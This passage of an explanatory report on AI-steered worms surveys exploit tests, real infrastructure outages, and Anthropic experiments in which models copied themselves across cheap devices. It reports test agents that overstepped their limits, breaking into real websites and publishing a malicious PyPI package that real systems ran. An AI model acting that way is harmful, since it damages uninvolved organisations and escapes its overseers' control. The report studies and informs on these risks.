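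Researchers at VulnCheck built an exploit that got around the shuffling, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. In principle, an AI could also adapt the attack to each server. Hacktron tested this in *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* by giving five models a working exploit and asking them to make it work on a different, isolated website. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 3 hours and 28 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours and 10 minutes. The three open-weight models failed. The best of them, GLM 5.3, got the exploit working locally but had not broken into the remote target after more than 20 hours.

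If a worm took three and a half hours per server and never failed, the number of infected servers could double every three and a half hours, several times faster than with the Toronto prototype. But the worm would need continuous access to one of the most capable commercial models, whose owners restrict and monitor this sort of use. An open-weight model would remove that obstacle, but the three that Hacktron tested failed, which may partly explain why no AI-steered PHP worm appeared. The test was small, with only one target, and Hacktron expects the gap between open-weight and commercial models to narrow.

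The variety of PHP servers may slow a determined attacker rather than stop one. Tom's Hardware notes that many vulnerable servers run exactly the same version of PHP. An attacker could use AI to prepare versions of the exploit for the most common setups and put them all into an ordinary worm. Nobody is known to have done this, and differences in add-ons and website software might make it impractical.

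PHP2Shell also falls short of what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, because it gives an attacker only the permissions that PHP has. The firewall attacker therefore needed a second flaw to take full control. A worm can spread with limited permissions, but it may not be able to wipe the whole machine.

A criminal who wants to attack every exposed server doesn't need a worm, because one well-connected computer can scan the whole IPv4 internet in under an hour. Hacktron suggests that stolen company data is often hard to sell and that the risk of prison deters people. In the same week, attackers exploited easier flaws in Plex, a program for running home media servers, and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and relay traffic. Someone also tried to use PHP2Shell to install a variant of the Mirai botnet, but the security company Sophos blocked the attempt.

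### Shai-Hulud, a worm that did not need open ports

The most important recent worm, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025 in npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and did not attack exposed servers. Programmers build software from npm packages, and one program may depend on hundreds written by strangers.

The worm ran when a developer or an automated build server installed an infected package. It searched the machine for credentials and sent them out. If it found credentials for publishing packages, it added itself to the developer's other packages and released them as updates, which other developers then installed. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages in the first outbreak.

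A second version followed in November 2025. Researchers at Wiz found credentials stolen by the malware in more than 25,000 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. This version could also try to delete the user's files if it failed to steal credentials or spread. Trust Wallet, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, later linked the outbreak to a theft of about $8.5 million from its users.

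Firewalls and home routers gave little protection because the victims downloaded the worm themselves, over connections their networks allowed. Patching didn't help either, and installing updates quickly could increase the risk of infection. A bank with few exposed servers may therefore be easier to attack through its programmers' laptops than through its website.

On the other hand, defenders can act centrally through npm. Its operators can remove infected packages and cancel stolen credentials, whereas nobody could recall a Slammer packet. Only people with permission to publish packages can pass the worm on, so there are far fewer possible carriers than victims.

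AI played a minor role at most. Palo Alto Networks' researchers thought a language model had probably helped to write one of the scripts in the first worm, partly because the script contained emojis and tidy comments, but this is weak evidence. The worm spread by following fixed rules and didn't need a model to do so. It succeeded because many developers keep powerful credentials on their machines.

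Attackers have continued to use this route. On the day PHP released its patches, someone published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to AI models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the malicious version collected passwords and cloud credentials from build servers and developers' laptops, but does not describe it copying itself. An AI-steered worm on such machines could find its next targets and an API key to keep itself running.

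### Test agents that reached real systems

AI agents have also broken into outside systems without anyone intending it. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a security test, several of its models had used a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet and had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had compromised real organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

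Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected. The models had been told that it wasn't. In one case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real website because it had the same name as the fictional company the model was supposed to attack. In another, an internal model could not find its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise.

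In the third case, the code travelled in a similar way to Shai-Hulud. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, apparently treating the library as part of the simulation. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The malicious code stole credentials from that system and reached further systems.

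Axios does not describe an AI copying itself in any of the three cases, and all the models seem to have been trying to finish their assigned tasks. They also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. But the methods were simple, such as exploiting weak passwords, and two of the organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

### Has anyone seen an AI-steered worm?

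As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an AI-steered worm spreading through live systems. Neither the cyber section of Anthropic's September report nor the accounts of the NCSC's November warning describe a self-spreading attack.

Some malware uses language models as it runs. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported LameHug, a spying program that used a Qwen model to write its commands but did not spread by itself. That November, Google's researchers described Promptflux, which was closer to a worm because it tried to copy itself to shared folders and removable drives. It used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but not to choose how to attack each machine. Google considered Promptflux experimental and found no sign that it could break into a victim's network.

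The lack of reports is better evidence against fast worms than slow ones. A worm that scanned the internet as Slammer did would quickly hit decoy servers and show up in the traffic that companies like Cloudflare monitor. A slow worm inside a few private networks would be much easier to miss. Investigators who found one might mistake it for a human intruder, since both would explore the network and try different methods. It can be hard to tell whether AI was involved at all, as Dream found with the hacked firewalls.

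AI companies can see how customers use their models, but not how people use open-weight models on private hardware. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are among the most notable it has found and are not typical. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them.

Victims may not know they have been attacked, or may keep quiet about it. Jamieson O'Reilly, who criticised Palisade's experiment for being too easy, told Information Age that confirmed break-ins usually become public weeks or months later. The attacks of October and November 2026 are recent enough that some victims may not have come forward yet.

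## What lies behind the exposed servers of banks, airlines and phone companies

Banks, airlines and phone companies keep most of their important systems off the public internet. A worm that took over a company's exposed servers could steal customers' data and shut down its website. Customers would usually lose the service itself only if the worm, or the company's response to it, also stopped systems behind those servers. How likely that is depends on how well the company separates its systems and which suppliers it relies on.

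### Banks

A bank has to expose its website, the servers behind its app, and the gateways that staff and suppliers use to log in remotely to the internet. It keeps its core ledger, which records each customer's balance, further inside its network, along with the systems that exchange payments with other banks. Card payments mostly bypass the exposed servers. A shop's terminal sends its request through the card network, so a card can work while the bank's website is down.

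The website and app of the French bank La Banque Postale went offline on 22 December 2025. According to Clubic's *La Banque Postale, La Poste, Caisse d'Épargne et Banque Populaire* (2025), attackers had flooded the link between a data centre and the internet, but payments used a different route. The bank spoke only of an "incident" and confirmed, in a statement carried by Imaz Press' *Les sites de La Poste et la Banque postale victimes d'un incident* (2025), that customers could still pay by card in shops.

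A year later, intruders got into another French bank, BRED, and stole data on fewer than 3% of its customers. Journal du Net's *La BRED suspend ses services en ligne après une attaque informatique* (2026) explains that the bank closed its website and app to prevent fraudulent transfers. Card payments, salary payments and scheduled direct debits continued, according to Clubic's *Identité et IBAN de clients volés lors d'une cyberattaque contre la BRED*, but small businesses that paid their suppliers through the app had to wait. BRED discovered the attack on 1 December 2026 and began restoring access on 3 December, according to Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026).

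The Dutch bank ING also shuts systems down at the first sign of trouble. In PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026), ING's technology chief says the bank always considers an intrusion worse than losing a service for a few hours. That policy is sensible for one bank, but if a worm alarmed many banks at once, much of a country's online banking could go offline even if the worm never reached any bank's ledger.

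The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows what can happen when inner systems are not kept separate. The thieves used the bank's connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Fortune (2016) reports that they tried to move $951 million from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and that $81 million reached the Philippines.

Bangladeshi police blamed the layout of the network. According to Fortune, they told reporters that technicians had put the SWIFT computers on the same network as about 5,000 other central bank machines that were accessible from the open internet. SWIFT called allegations that it was responsible "false, inaccurate and misleading". It said in its statement, published by CTMfile, that the bank was responsible for its own connected systems, starting with basic password protection. SWIFT also said that the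 thieves' malware had not affected its network or core messaging, according to Fortune, although the malware could hide traces of fraudulent transfers on a customer's own computers.

If the police were right about the layout, a worm could have taken the same path. A destructive one might have cut the central bank off from SWIFT, but every other bank could have kept sending payments. To stop payments across a country, a worm would have to disable the payment network, a supplier that many banks share, or many banks' connections at once.

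### What bank regulators have said about AI

Financial regulators became more worried during 2026. In April, a group convened by the Bank of England said the industry was "prepared" for the risks from new AI models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Less than a month later, the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, warned in a joint statement that the best models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost.

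*Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes more warnings, issued on 7 July. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, expects AI to strengthen defences eventually but to favour attackers in the short to medium term. The Bank of England added that faster and more frequent patching could itself cause disruption if firms manage the changes badly. The European Central Bank gave 110 banks until the end of October to produce plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks.

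Regulators have focused much of their attention on recovery. British supervisors have encouraged the largest banks to look into "bare metal" systems, which are completely independent of a bank's main technology and could take over if an attacker compromised it. The supervisors have not made these systems compulsory, and Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките* notes that they are expensive to build and maintain. In Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), an unnamed executive at a large European bank worries about major damage to banks and markets within six months. The same article reports that the US security company CrowdStrike thinks someone in China probably used two AI agents, one of them Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks.

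Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, warned in a letter quoted in The Western Journal's *AI-Powered Cyber Attacks Could Soon Devastate the Banking System* that AI-enabled attacks could undermine confidence across the whole financial system, especially because so many firms depend on a few outside providers. None of these warnings specifically describes a worm, and regulators have reasons to err on the side of alarm. But a worm that disabled one of these providers could interrupt service at many banks without infecting the banks themselves.

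### Airlines and airports

An airline exposes its booking site, its app and the systems it shares with travel agents. It also has to check in passengers, match them to their bags and track its crews. These jobs run on fairly ordinary computers, many of which belong to suppliers. Air traffic control uses networks that the airlines do not run, and the systems that fly the aircraft are separate from both. A worm could therefore ground an airline's flights by disabling the computers used for jobs such as check-in or crew tracking, without reaching the systems that fly the aircraft.

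Collins Aerospace is one of the shared suppliers. Its MUSE software lets several airlines use the same check-in desks and kiosks, which saves money, according to Computer Weekly. Late on Friday 19 September 2025, ransomware disabled MUSE, and staff at Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and Dublin went back to manual procedures. The EU's cybersecurity agency confirmed the following Monday that ransomware was the cause, according to Bloomberg's *Ransomware Hack Caused European Airport Delays, Canceled Flights* (2025). Michigan Public's *Cyberattack disrupts check-in systems at major European airports* (2025) reports that Berlin's airport cut its connections to the affected systems.

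Collins tried to rebuild the system and then found that the attackers were still inside, according to an internal Heathrow memo described in TechRepublic's *Ransomware Attack Disrupted Airports Across Europe, Cyber Agency Confirms*. The memo also estimated that the attack might have affected more than 1,000 computers. Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel 140 of Monday's 276 departures because Collins could not yet supply a secure version of the system.

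The actual number of cancellations seems to have been lower. Reporter.gr's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση πίσω από το blackout στα αεροδρόμια της Ευρώπης*, based on a Reuters report, gives 60 cancellations that day out of about 550 arrivals and departures. That is about 11%, close to the 10% of flights Brussels cancelled throughout the disruption, according to *Collins Aerospace cyberattack* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Staff there checked passengers in on iPads and laptops. Dublin reported minimal impact, while Berlin was still doing most check-in and boarding by hand on 24 September (Adams, 2025, *Disruptions Continue at BER Due to Cyberattack on Baggage System*). The damage from the same failure can therefore vary widely, depending partly on how well each airport copes without its computers.

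Air traffic control is a harder target, but its failure would affect every airline at once. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs nationwide for almost five hours. The FAA found no evidence of a cyberattack. A contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a flood of network traffic overwhelmed older FAA equipment. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the network became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft flying between airports.

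The head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was "a bad installation" and that the failure had exposed an unknown weakness in the network's design. L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, though the ground stop did not cause all of them.

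The flood was surprisingly small. The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second, less than a tenth of what an average Slammer-infected machine sent. The two kinds of traffic are not equivalent, but a worm that got into a network like this one might stop flights simply by searching for more machines to infect, without breaking into any radar or radio equipment. The worm would still have to get into the network, and nothing in the official accounts suggests that anyone could have caused the flood from the internet.

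The failure did not cause any crashes either. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and controllers used the remaining radio and radar to bring them down safely. Aircraft also carry a collision-avoidance system that communicates directly with other aircraft and does not need the FAA's network, according to Newsbomb's *Χάος με τις αερομεταφορές στις ΗΠΑ* (2026). The engineers ended the flood by blocking traffic from two sites, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. They also switched off the function involved on about 60 similar routers.

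Air traffic control depends on phone companies too. In September 2025, Dallas's two main airports stopped flights for about five hours after a telecoms supplier's data service failed. American Airlines, which cancelled more than 530 flights that day, said someone had cut two fibre-optic cables, the main connection and its backup. According to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, the FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked.

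### Phone companies

Like other businesses, a phone company has an online shop and a customer portal, but these are largely separate from its network. In the network, routers carry traffic between cities, a core system checks which phones may connect and sets up their calls, and engineers control all of this through management systems. Customers also have equipment in their homes, which the Mirai variant disrupted in Germany. Losing the core or the management systems can cut off every customer, while losing the portal is only a nuisance.

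Japan's largest mobile operator, NTT Docomo, had a data breach and a network failure in the same week of November 2026. Intruders broke into its shop and customer portal and took up to about 300,000 customer records. Docomo shut both sites, and later that day its newest 5G network began to fail. The company said it had found no sign of an attack behind the network failure, according to Mynavi News' *NTTドコモで約30万件のユーザー情報が流出、通信障害も5日22時の時点で復旧せず* (2026).

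The failure affected about 1.59 million users, and the company traced it to overloaded equipment, according to Report's *В Японии вновь произошел масштабный сбой в работе мобильной связи* (2026). The network failed twice more that month. The third failure lasted about six hours, and Jiji Press' *NTT Docomo Hit by Another Network Glitch* attributes it to congestion in a switching system that handles signals from base stations. Without an official account, people could easily have assumed that the hackers had brought the network down.

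Other phone companies have lost data while calls continued. TechRadar's *Major telco breach sees 6.2 million users have personal info leaked* (2026) reports that attackers took the details of 6.2 million customers from the Dutch operator Odido in February 2026, but its services kept running. In November, the website and app of Zero1, a small operator in Singapore, went down for about eight days after what it called a data security incident. The Straits Times' *Zero1 restores website, app after more than a week of disruption* (2026) says customers could not log in to pay bills or activate SIM cards, but their phones worked. Zero1 rents its network from Singtel, so its website and network belong to different companies.

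The separation may be less reassuring than it used to be, because phone networks now run on much the same kind of software as other businesses. Verizon blamed a software issue after its US network failed for much of 14 January 2026. According to experts interviewed for NPR's *Verizon just had a big outage. Here's what we know* (2026), networks once built from specialised hardware now consist largely of software and cloud services, which makes them more flexible but creates more opportunities for faults and attacks. A worm that exploits common server software may therefore be able to infect more of a phone company's systems than it could have 15 years ago.

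Attackers have also taken over the routers that carry other people's traffic. US officials said in 2024 that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. The group collected call records and reached some of the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries reported that such groups had taken over large backbone routers and used trusted connections to move into other networks. The agencies had seen them exploit publicly known flaws, but no zero-days.

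Salt Typhoon seems to have wanted information, and customers noticed nothing. An attacker with the same control of the routers could probably have interrupted service instead. But the operation is weak evidence about worms, because people ran it and chose its targets. Attackers also need different exploits for routers from different manufacturers, which would slow an ordinary worm more than an AI-steered one.

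### Kyivstar

On 12 December 2023, attackers cut off phone service for some 24 million users of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. Illia Vitiuk, cybersecurity chief at Ukraine's security service, said in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2024) that the attackers had wiped thousands of virtual servers and PCs and "completely destroyed the core of a telecoms operator". The security service suspects Russian intelligence, according to The Moscow Times (2024).

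Kyivstar disputes this. A spokesperson told The Kyiv Independent that the attack had affected only some of the systems responsible for communication, and that staff and partners had restored them within a few days. The speed of the recovery somewhat supports the company's account. Most services were back on 14 December and all by 20 December, which would be very quick for an operator that had to rebuild its entire core. But good backups could also explain the speed, and both sides had an interest in how serious the attack looked.

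The phone outage also disrupted some banks, cash machines, shop payment terminals and air raid sirens, according to The Record's *Ukraine telecom cyberattack one of ‘highest-impact’ hacks of the war*. Even if a bank keeps its ledger fully isolated, its cash machines can still stop working if they rely on another company's mobile network.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best evidence about what happens when millions of business computers fail together comes from an accident on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software. The software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. Machines that received the update crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows.

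Those machines were concentrated in large organisations, so the effects were far greater than one would expect from the percentage. Airlines around the world cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking software could not catch up with the changes. It put the cost at about $500 million. Some bank customers could not log in to their accounts, and some bank staff could not log in to their computers. The outage also disrupted emergency call centres in several US states, but mobile networks generally kept working.

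CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the machines that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, often in person. CrowdStrike said that about 97% were back online six days after the update.

A destructive worm would in some ways be worse than the CrowdStrike outage. The affected machines kept their data, everyone knew the cause within hours, and nobody was trying to obstruct the repairs. If a worm had wiped the same 8.5 million machines, their owners would have had to restore each one from a backup, assuming one had survived, and keep the worm from getting back in.

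But those machines would also be much harder for a worm to reach. CrowdStrike's update passed through its customers' firewalls on a trusted channel, while a worm would have to find a way into each network. The accident is therefore a better guide to the damage a successful worm could do than to the chance that a worm would succeed. An attacker could avoid this difficulty by taking over a supplier's update channel, as NotPetya's creators did with a supplier much smaller than CrowdStrike.

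It also supports the Bank of England's warning about hurried patching. Banks and airlines that install every security update immediately are safer from worms but more exposed to an update that breaks their computers.

### How long recovery took

| Event | What stopped | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| US air traffic control, November 2026 | Part of the FAA's network, which a flood of traffic overwhelmed | Under 5 hours, but airlines needed the weekend to catch up |
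| Docomo's third failure, November 2026 | An overloaded switching system | About 6 hours |
| BRED, December 2026 | Online banking, which the bank shut down itself | Access began to return after about 2 days |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Mobile service, after attackers wiped servers | 2 days for most services, 8 for all |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows machines | About 5 days at Delta; 6 days for 97% of machines |
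| Collins Aerospace, September 2025 | Shared check-in software, after a ransomware attack | 10 days before Brussels began to receive a replacement |

Congestion usually clears within hours once engineers find and block its source. Recovery takes days when people have to rebuild software or visit each machine, even if no data is lost. Collins took longest to recover, probably in part because the attackers were still in its systems after the first rebuild.

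A large worm could lengthen these recovery times because its victims would all need help at the same time. When Kyivstar was attacked, it could call on outside specialists who were not also helping phone companies across Europe. Still, none of these events stopped a national service for weeks, and in several of them customers had an alternative, such as a card or a handwritten boarding pass.

### Does stopping a bank or an airline take special skills?

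Halstead and Righetti argue that attacks on critical infrastructure require "a much broader suite of capabilities" than a worm, which mainly requires a good exploit. To damage a power grid, an attacker also has to understand its specialised equipment, get access to it and work out how to make it fail. Halstead and Righetti consider physical damage "very challenging", and their main example is Stuxnet, an American and Israeli worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The malware alone cost millions to tens of millions of dollars. A former CIA director estimated that the whole operation, including spies and mock centrifuges for testing, cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

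However, an attacker can stop flights or online banking without breaking any equipment. Researchers called the ransomware used against Collins "incredibly basic", according to Airport Technology. BlueDot Impact cites Colonial Pipeline, an American company that shut down its fuel pipeline after a ransomware attack in 2021 and paid a $4.4 million ransom. The ransomware had infected Colonial's office network, and the company stopped the pipeline as a precaution. Both attackers caused serious disruption without needing to know how to control an aircraft or a pump.

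Even industrial equipment is sometimes easy to reach. In April 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were exploiting industrial devices that their owners had connected to the internet for remote monitoring, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). But once hackers are inside such a device, causing a lasting failure takes knowledge that a scanning tool does not provide.

Disabling ordinary computers doesn't always stop a bank or an airline, however. Criminals attack large numbers of companies with ransomware every year, and most of those attacks don't delay flights. After the Collins attack, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that very large disruptions of the physical world were still the exception, according to Reporter.gr. To stop a company's operations, an attacker has to hit a system that the company can't do without for even a few days, and outsiders often don't know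 which one that is.

A worm's author needs less of that knowledge because the worm, like Slammer, attacks everything it can reach. A worm that infected thousands of suppliers would probably disable a few important ones, even if its author didn't know which they were. The skills argument is therefore convincing for physical damage and for thefts like the one in Bangladesh, but much less so for a few days of cancelled flights or online banking outages.

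Kyivstar falls somewhere between the two. Its attackers needed no special machinery, but they spent at least seven months inside the company. They had some access from May 2023 and full access only from November, according to Vitiuk. AI may shorten this kind of work. The FBI reported in November 2026 that some intrusions using an AI-powered tool called ARTEX had gained privileged access in under three hours, according to Khaleej Times. But privileged access to one part of a network may not give control of a phone company's core, and an AI-steered worm would still have to reach the core without attracting attention.

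## Servers compared with home computers, phones and household devices

Most devices on the internet are phones, laptops, routers, cameras and televisions rather than servers, and hardly any of their owners employ somebody to defend them. A worm that could spread among these devices would have far more targets than one limited to servers. But many of them are harder to reach than a server, and losing one usually matters less.

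### Reaching a device in somebody's home

Unlike a server, a home computer does not have to accept connections from strangers. Its router drops connections that start outside the home network, and Windows has come with a firewall switched on since 2004. Many of the home computers that the Blaster worm infected in 2003 had neither protection. A similar worm today would find few home computers by scanning, so it would have to arrive another way, such as in a download or from another device in the same home.

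Phones are also hard to find by scanning. Mobile operators usually put many phones behind one public address, much as a home router does with household devices, and phones run few programs that wait for connections from strangers. But phones accept calls and messages, which reach them through the servers of companies like Apple and Tencent. A flaw in the app that handles those calls or messages can let an attacker in even if the phone has no open ports.

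Routers and cameras are easier to reach from the internet. A router has to connect directly to the internet, and some routers let anyone online open their administration pages. Owners often make their cameras reachable so they can watch them remotely, or the camera creates a port mapping without the owner's approval. The Mirai worm found hundreds of thousands of such devices by scanning.

### Kimwolf and the TV boxes

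A botnet called Kimwolf infected about two million devices within months, most of them TV boxes, which connect a television to streaming services. TV boxes normally sit behind a router, which should make them as hard to reach as laptops. According to Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, the same operators had been infecting Linux-based household devices under the name AISURU since August 2024, and moved on to Android TV boxes about a year later. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company QiAnXin XLab had counted 1.8 million infected devices by December. Synthient's *A broken system fueling botnets* puts the number at 2 million or more.

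Kimwolf got past home routers through residential proxy services, which rent out people's home internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that the software behind these services often comes hidden in apps and games. It runs on a device inside the home, and Kimwolf's operators discovered that some services would pass commands to other devices on the same home network. The router did not block these commands because they arrived over a connection that a device inside the home had opened.

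Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies* reports Synthient's finding that at least 67% of the infected devices had a maintenance interface called Android Debug Bridge (ADB) switched on by default, with no check on who was connecting. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* notes that standard Android leaves ADB off until the owner enables it in a developers' menu. The problem therefore mostly affects cheap, off-brand boxes that run a modified version of Android, and affects the big manufacturers' televisions much less. SecurityWeek reports that many of the newly infected boxes were sold with the malware already on them.

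It is hard to say how many homes an attacker could reach this way. Krebs on Security (2025) published counts for ten proxy services in October 2025 by Spur, a company that tracks proxies. The counts total about 53 million proxies, roughly as many as the exposed PHP servers that Censys counted a year later. However, the same home can appear in several services, and one provider, Oxylabs, disputed Spur's figures for how fast the Oxylabs network had grown. Counting internet addresses is even less reliable. Synthient saw around 12 million Kimwolf addresses each week, about six for every infected device, probably because home connections change address often.

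Kimwolf does not seem to have been a worm in the strict sense, because its operators sent the malware out through rented proxies instead of having each infected device attack the next. The proxy providers could therefore block that route. Synthient warned 11 of them on 17 December 2025 and found that all were vulnerable to some degree. IPIDEA, the Chinese service that Kimwolf used most, closed off access to home networks ten days later. Krebs on Security then found signs that the operators might also have direct access to Badbox 2.0, another botnet of Android devices, in which case they would not need the proxies.

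Household devices also turn up in offices. Infoblox, which provides network services to organisations, found that nearly a quarter of its customers had a device in one of the proxy services that Kimwolf targeted, according to Krebs on Security. A streaming box in a meeting room, or an employee's phone with a game that connects it to a proxy service, could let an attacker get behind a company's firewall. Whether the attacker could then reach anything important would depend on how the company's network is segmented.

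### How alike the targets are, and how fast they get patches

An ordinary worm needs many machines that are vulnerable to the same exploit. Home computers and phones are very good targets in this respect. The 8.5 million machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage were less than 1% of all Windows machines, so there must be more than 850 million in total, and most run one of a few versions. Servers vary more, which is probably why PHP2Shell was so hard to turn into a worm. TV boxes come from many obscure manufacturers, but if 67% of Kimwolf's boxes had the same open interface, one method would have worked on about 1.3 million of them.

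Home computers and phones are alike, but quick patching offsets the risk this creates. Microsoft, Apple and Google send updates directly to their users, and most devices install them automatically. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, Bruce Schneier said that phones and computers are as secure as they are because the engineers who design them are still around to write patches.

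Companies are slower to patch their servers, partly because they want to check that an update won't break something, so a server may well get its patch later than a phone does. They take a median of 43 days, which gives attackers plenty of time. With the PHP flaws, the first known attempt at an attack came before the patches existed.

Household devices are even harder to patch, though Schneier was a bit too pessimistic when he said the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy another. Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' routers with a software update after the Mirai variant crashed them. It could do this because it knew which routers its customers had and could send them updates. Nobody may be doing that for an off-brand TV box, and Synthient advises owners of infected boxes to wipe or destroy them.

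### WeWorm, an AI-built worm for phones

In September 2026 Calif, the security company that had found the PHP flaws, showed that AI can help to build a worm for phones too. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes a worm that spreads through calls on WeChat, the messaging and payments app that nearly everyone in China uses. In the demonstration, an Android phone called an iPhone and took over its WeChat account while the iPhone was still ringing. The iPhone then did the same to a second Android phone. The owners did not have to touch their phones. Declining the call stops that attempt, but the worm can call again while the owner is asleep.

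Calif says AI can already do most of the work of building such a worm, while its team decided what to target and how to test the worm safely. The company says it took about two days to find the flaw and write the first exploit, and another week to build the worm. It thinks a larger team would once have needed months.

Calif's own timeline looks a little slower. The AI found the flaw in July, and the engineers became aware of it on the 23rd. They had an exploit for Android on 30 July and one for iPhones on 2 August. They finished the worm on 11 August, 19 days after learning of the flaw, though a ban on Calif's WeChat accounts took up about four of those days. That is still very little time for a worm that works on both main kinds of phone.

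The worm can only attack people who have the infected account on their friend list. Calif thinks this is not much of a barrier, probably correctly, because an attacker can take over a friend's account first. Each new victim also supplies a new list of people to call, so the worm wastes far fewer attempts than one that scans at random. A takeover lasts only seconds. If every infected account took over one new account a minute, the worm would reach a billion accounts after 30 doublings, or half an hour. It would be slower in practice because friends have many of the same friends and some phones are off, but people would still have little time to react.

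However, WeWorm gives an attacker control of only the WeChat account, not the whole phone. It therefore doesn't meet Halstead and Righetti's definition of an elite exploit, even though it could reach a hundred times as many devices as the definition requires. Calif says an attacker could take over the whole phone by combining WeWorm with other flaws Calif has reported.

WeWorm also depends on one company's service. Calif told Tencent, which owns WeChat, about the flaw on 24 July. Tencent released new versions of the app on 21 August, and a week later Calif confirmed that a change on Tencent's servers had blocked the exploit for all users, including those who had not updated. This took five weeks, but in an emergency Tencent could presumably have switched off calls within hours. Nobody had that kind of control over all the database servers that Slammer attacked.

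According to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*, Tencent says it has fixed the flaw and has no reason to believe it affected any users. Tencent has not published an advisory, and Calif would not say whether the fix removed the flaw or only blocked the exploit. Calif sells security research and benefits from alarming demonstrations, but Tencent has confirmed that the flaw was real and exploitable.

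### Can a TV box run an AI model?

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports experiments on whether household devices could run a self-copying model. Zhou and Freeman work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They concluded that small models could be only months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes.

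To test whether such devices could run a model, the researchers bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and linked them together. They ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, which is too large to fit in one box's memory. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each box held two of the model's layers, the stages of calculation that a model goes through in order. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about one word every three or four seconds.

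The researchers also tested whether a small model could set up a working AI on unfamiliar equipment. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, did so on eight of nine types of hardware. The types included small developer boards, Apple computers, a PC with a powerful graphics card and a Google data-centre chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Someone writing an ordinary worm would have to prepare for each type in advance. The model also did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Its success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later generations, according to Centrum.cz.

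To test spreading, the team set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, put an AI agent on one and told it to copy itself to the others. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

However, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and did not fit on the devices it was attacking. According to Tom's Hardware, it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. The AI-steered worm therefore relied on an outside server, and someone could have stopped it by switching that server off. None of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the process unless GLM-5.2 directed them. They could query a larger model for help but could not make good use of that option.

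### The gap between small models and capable ones

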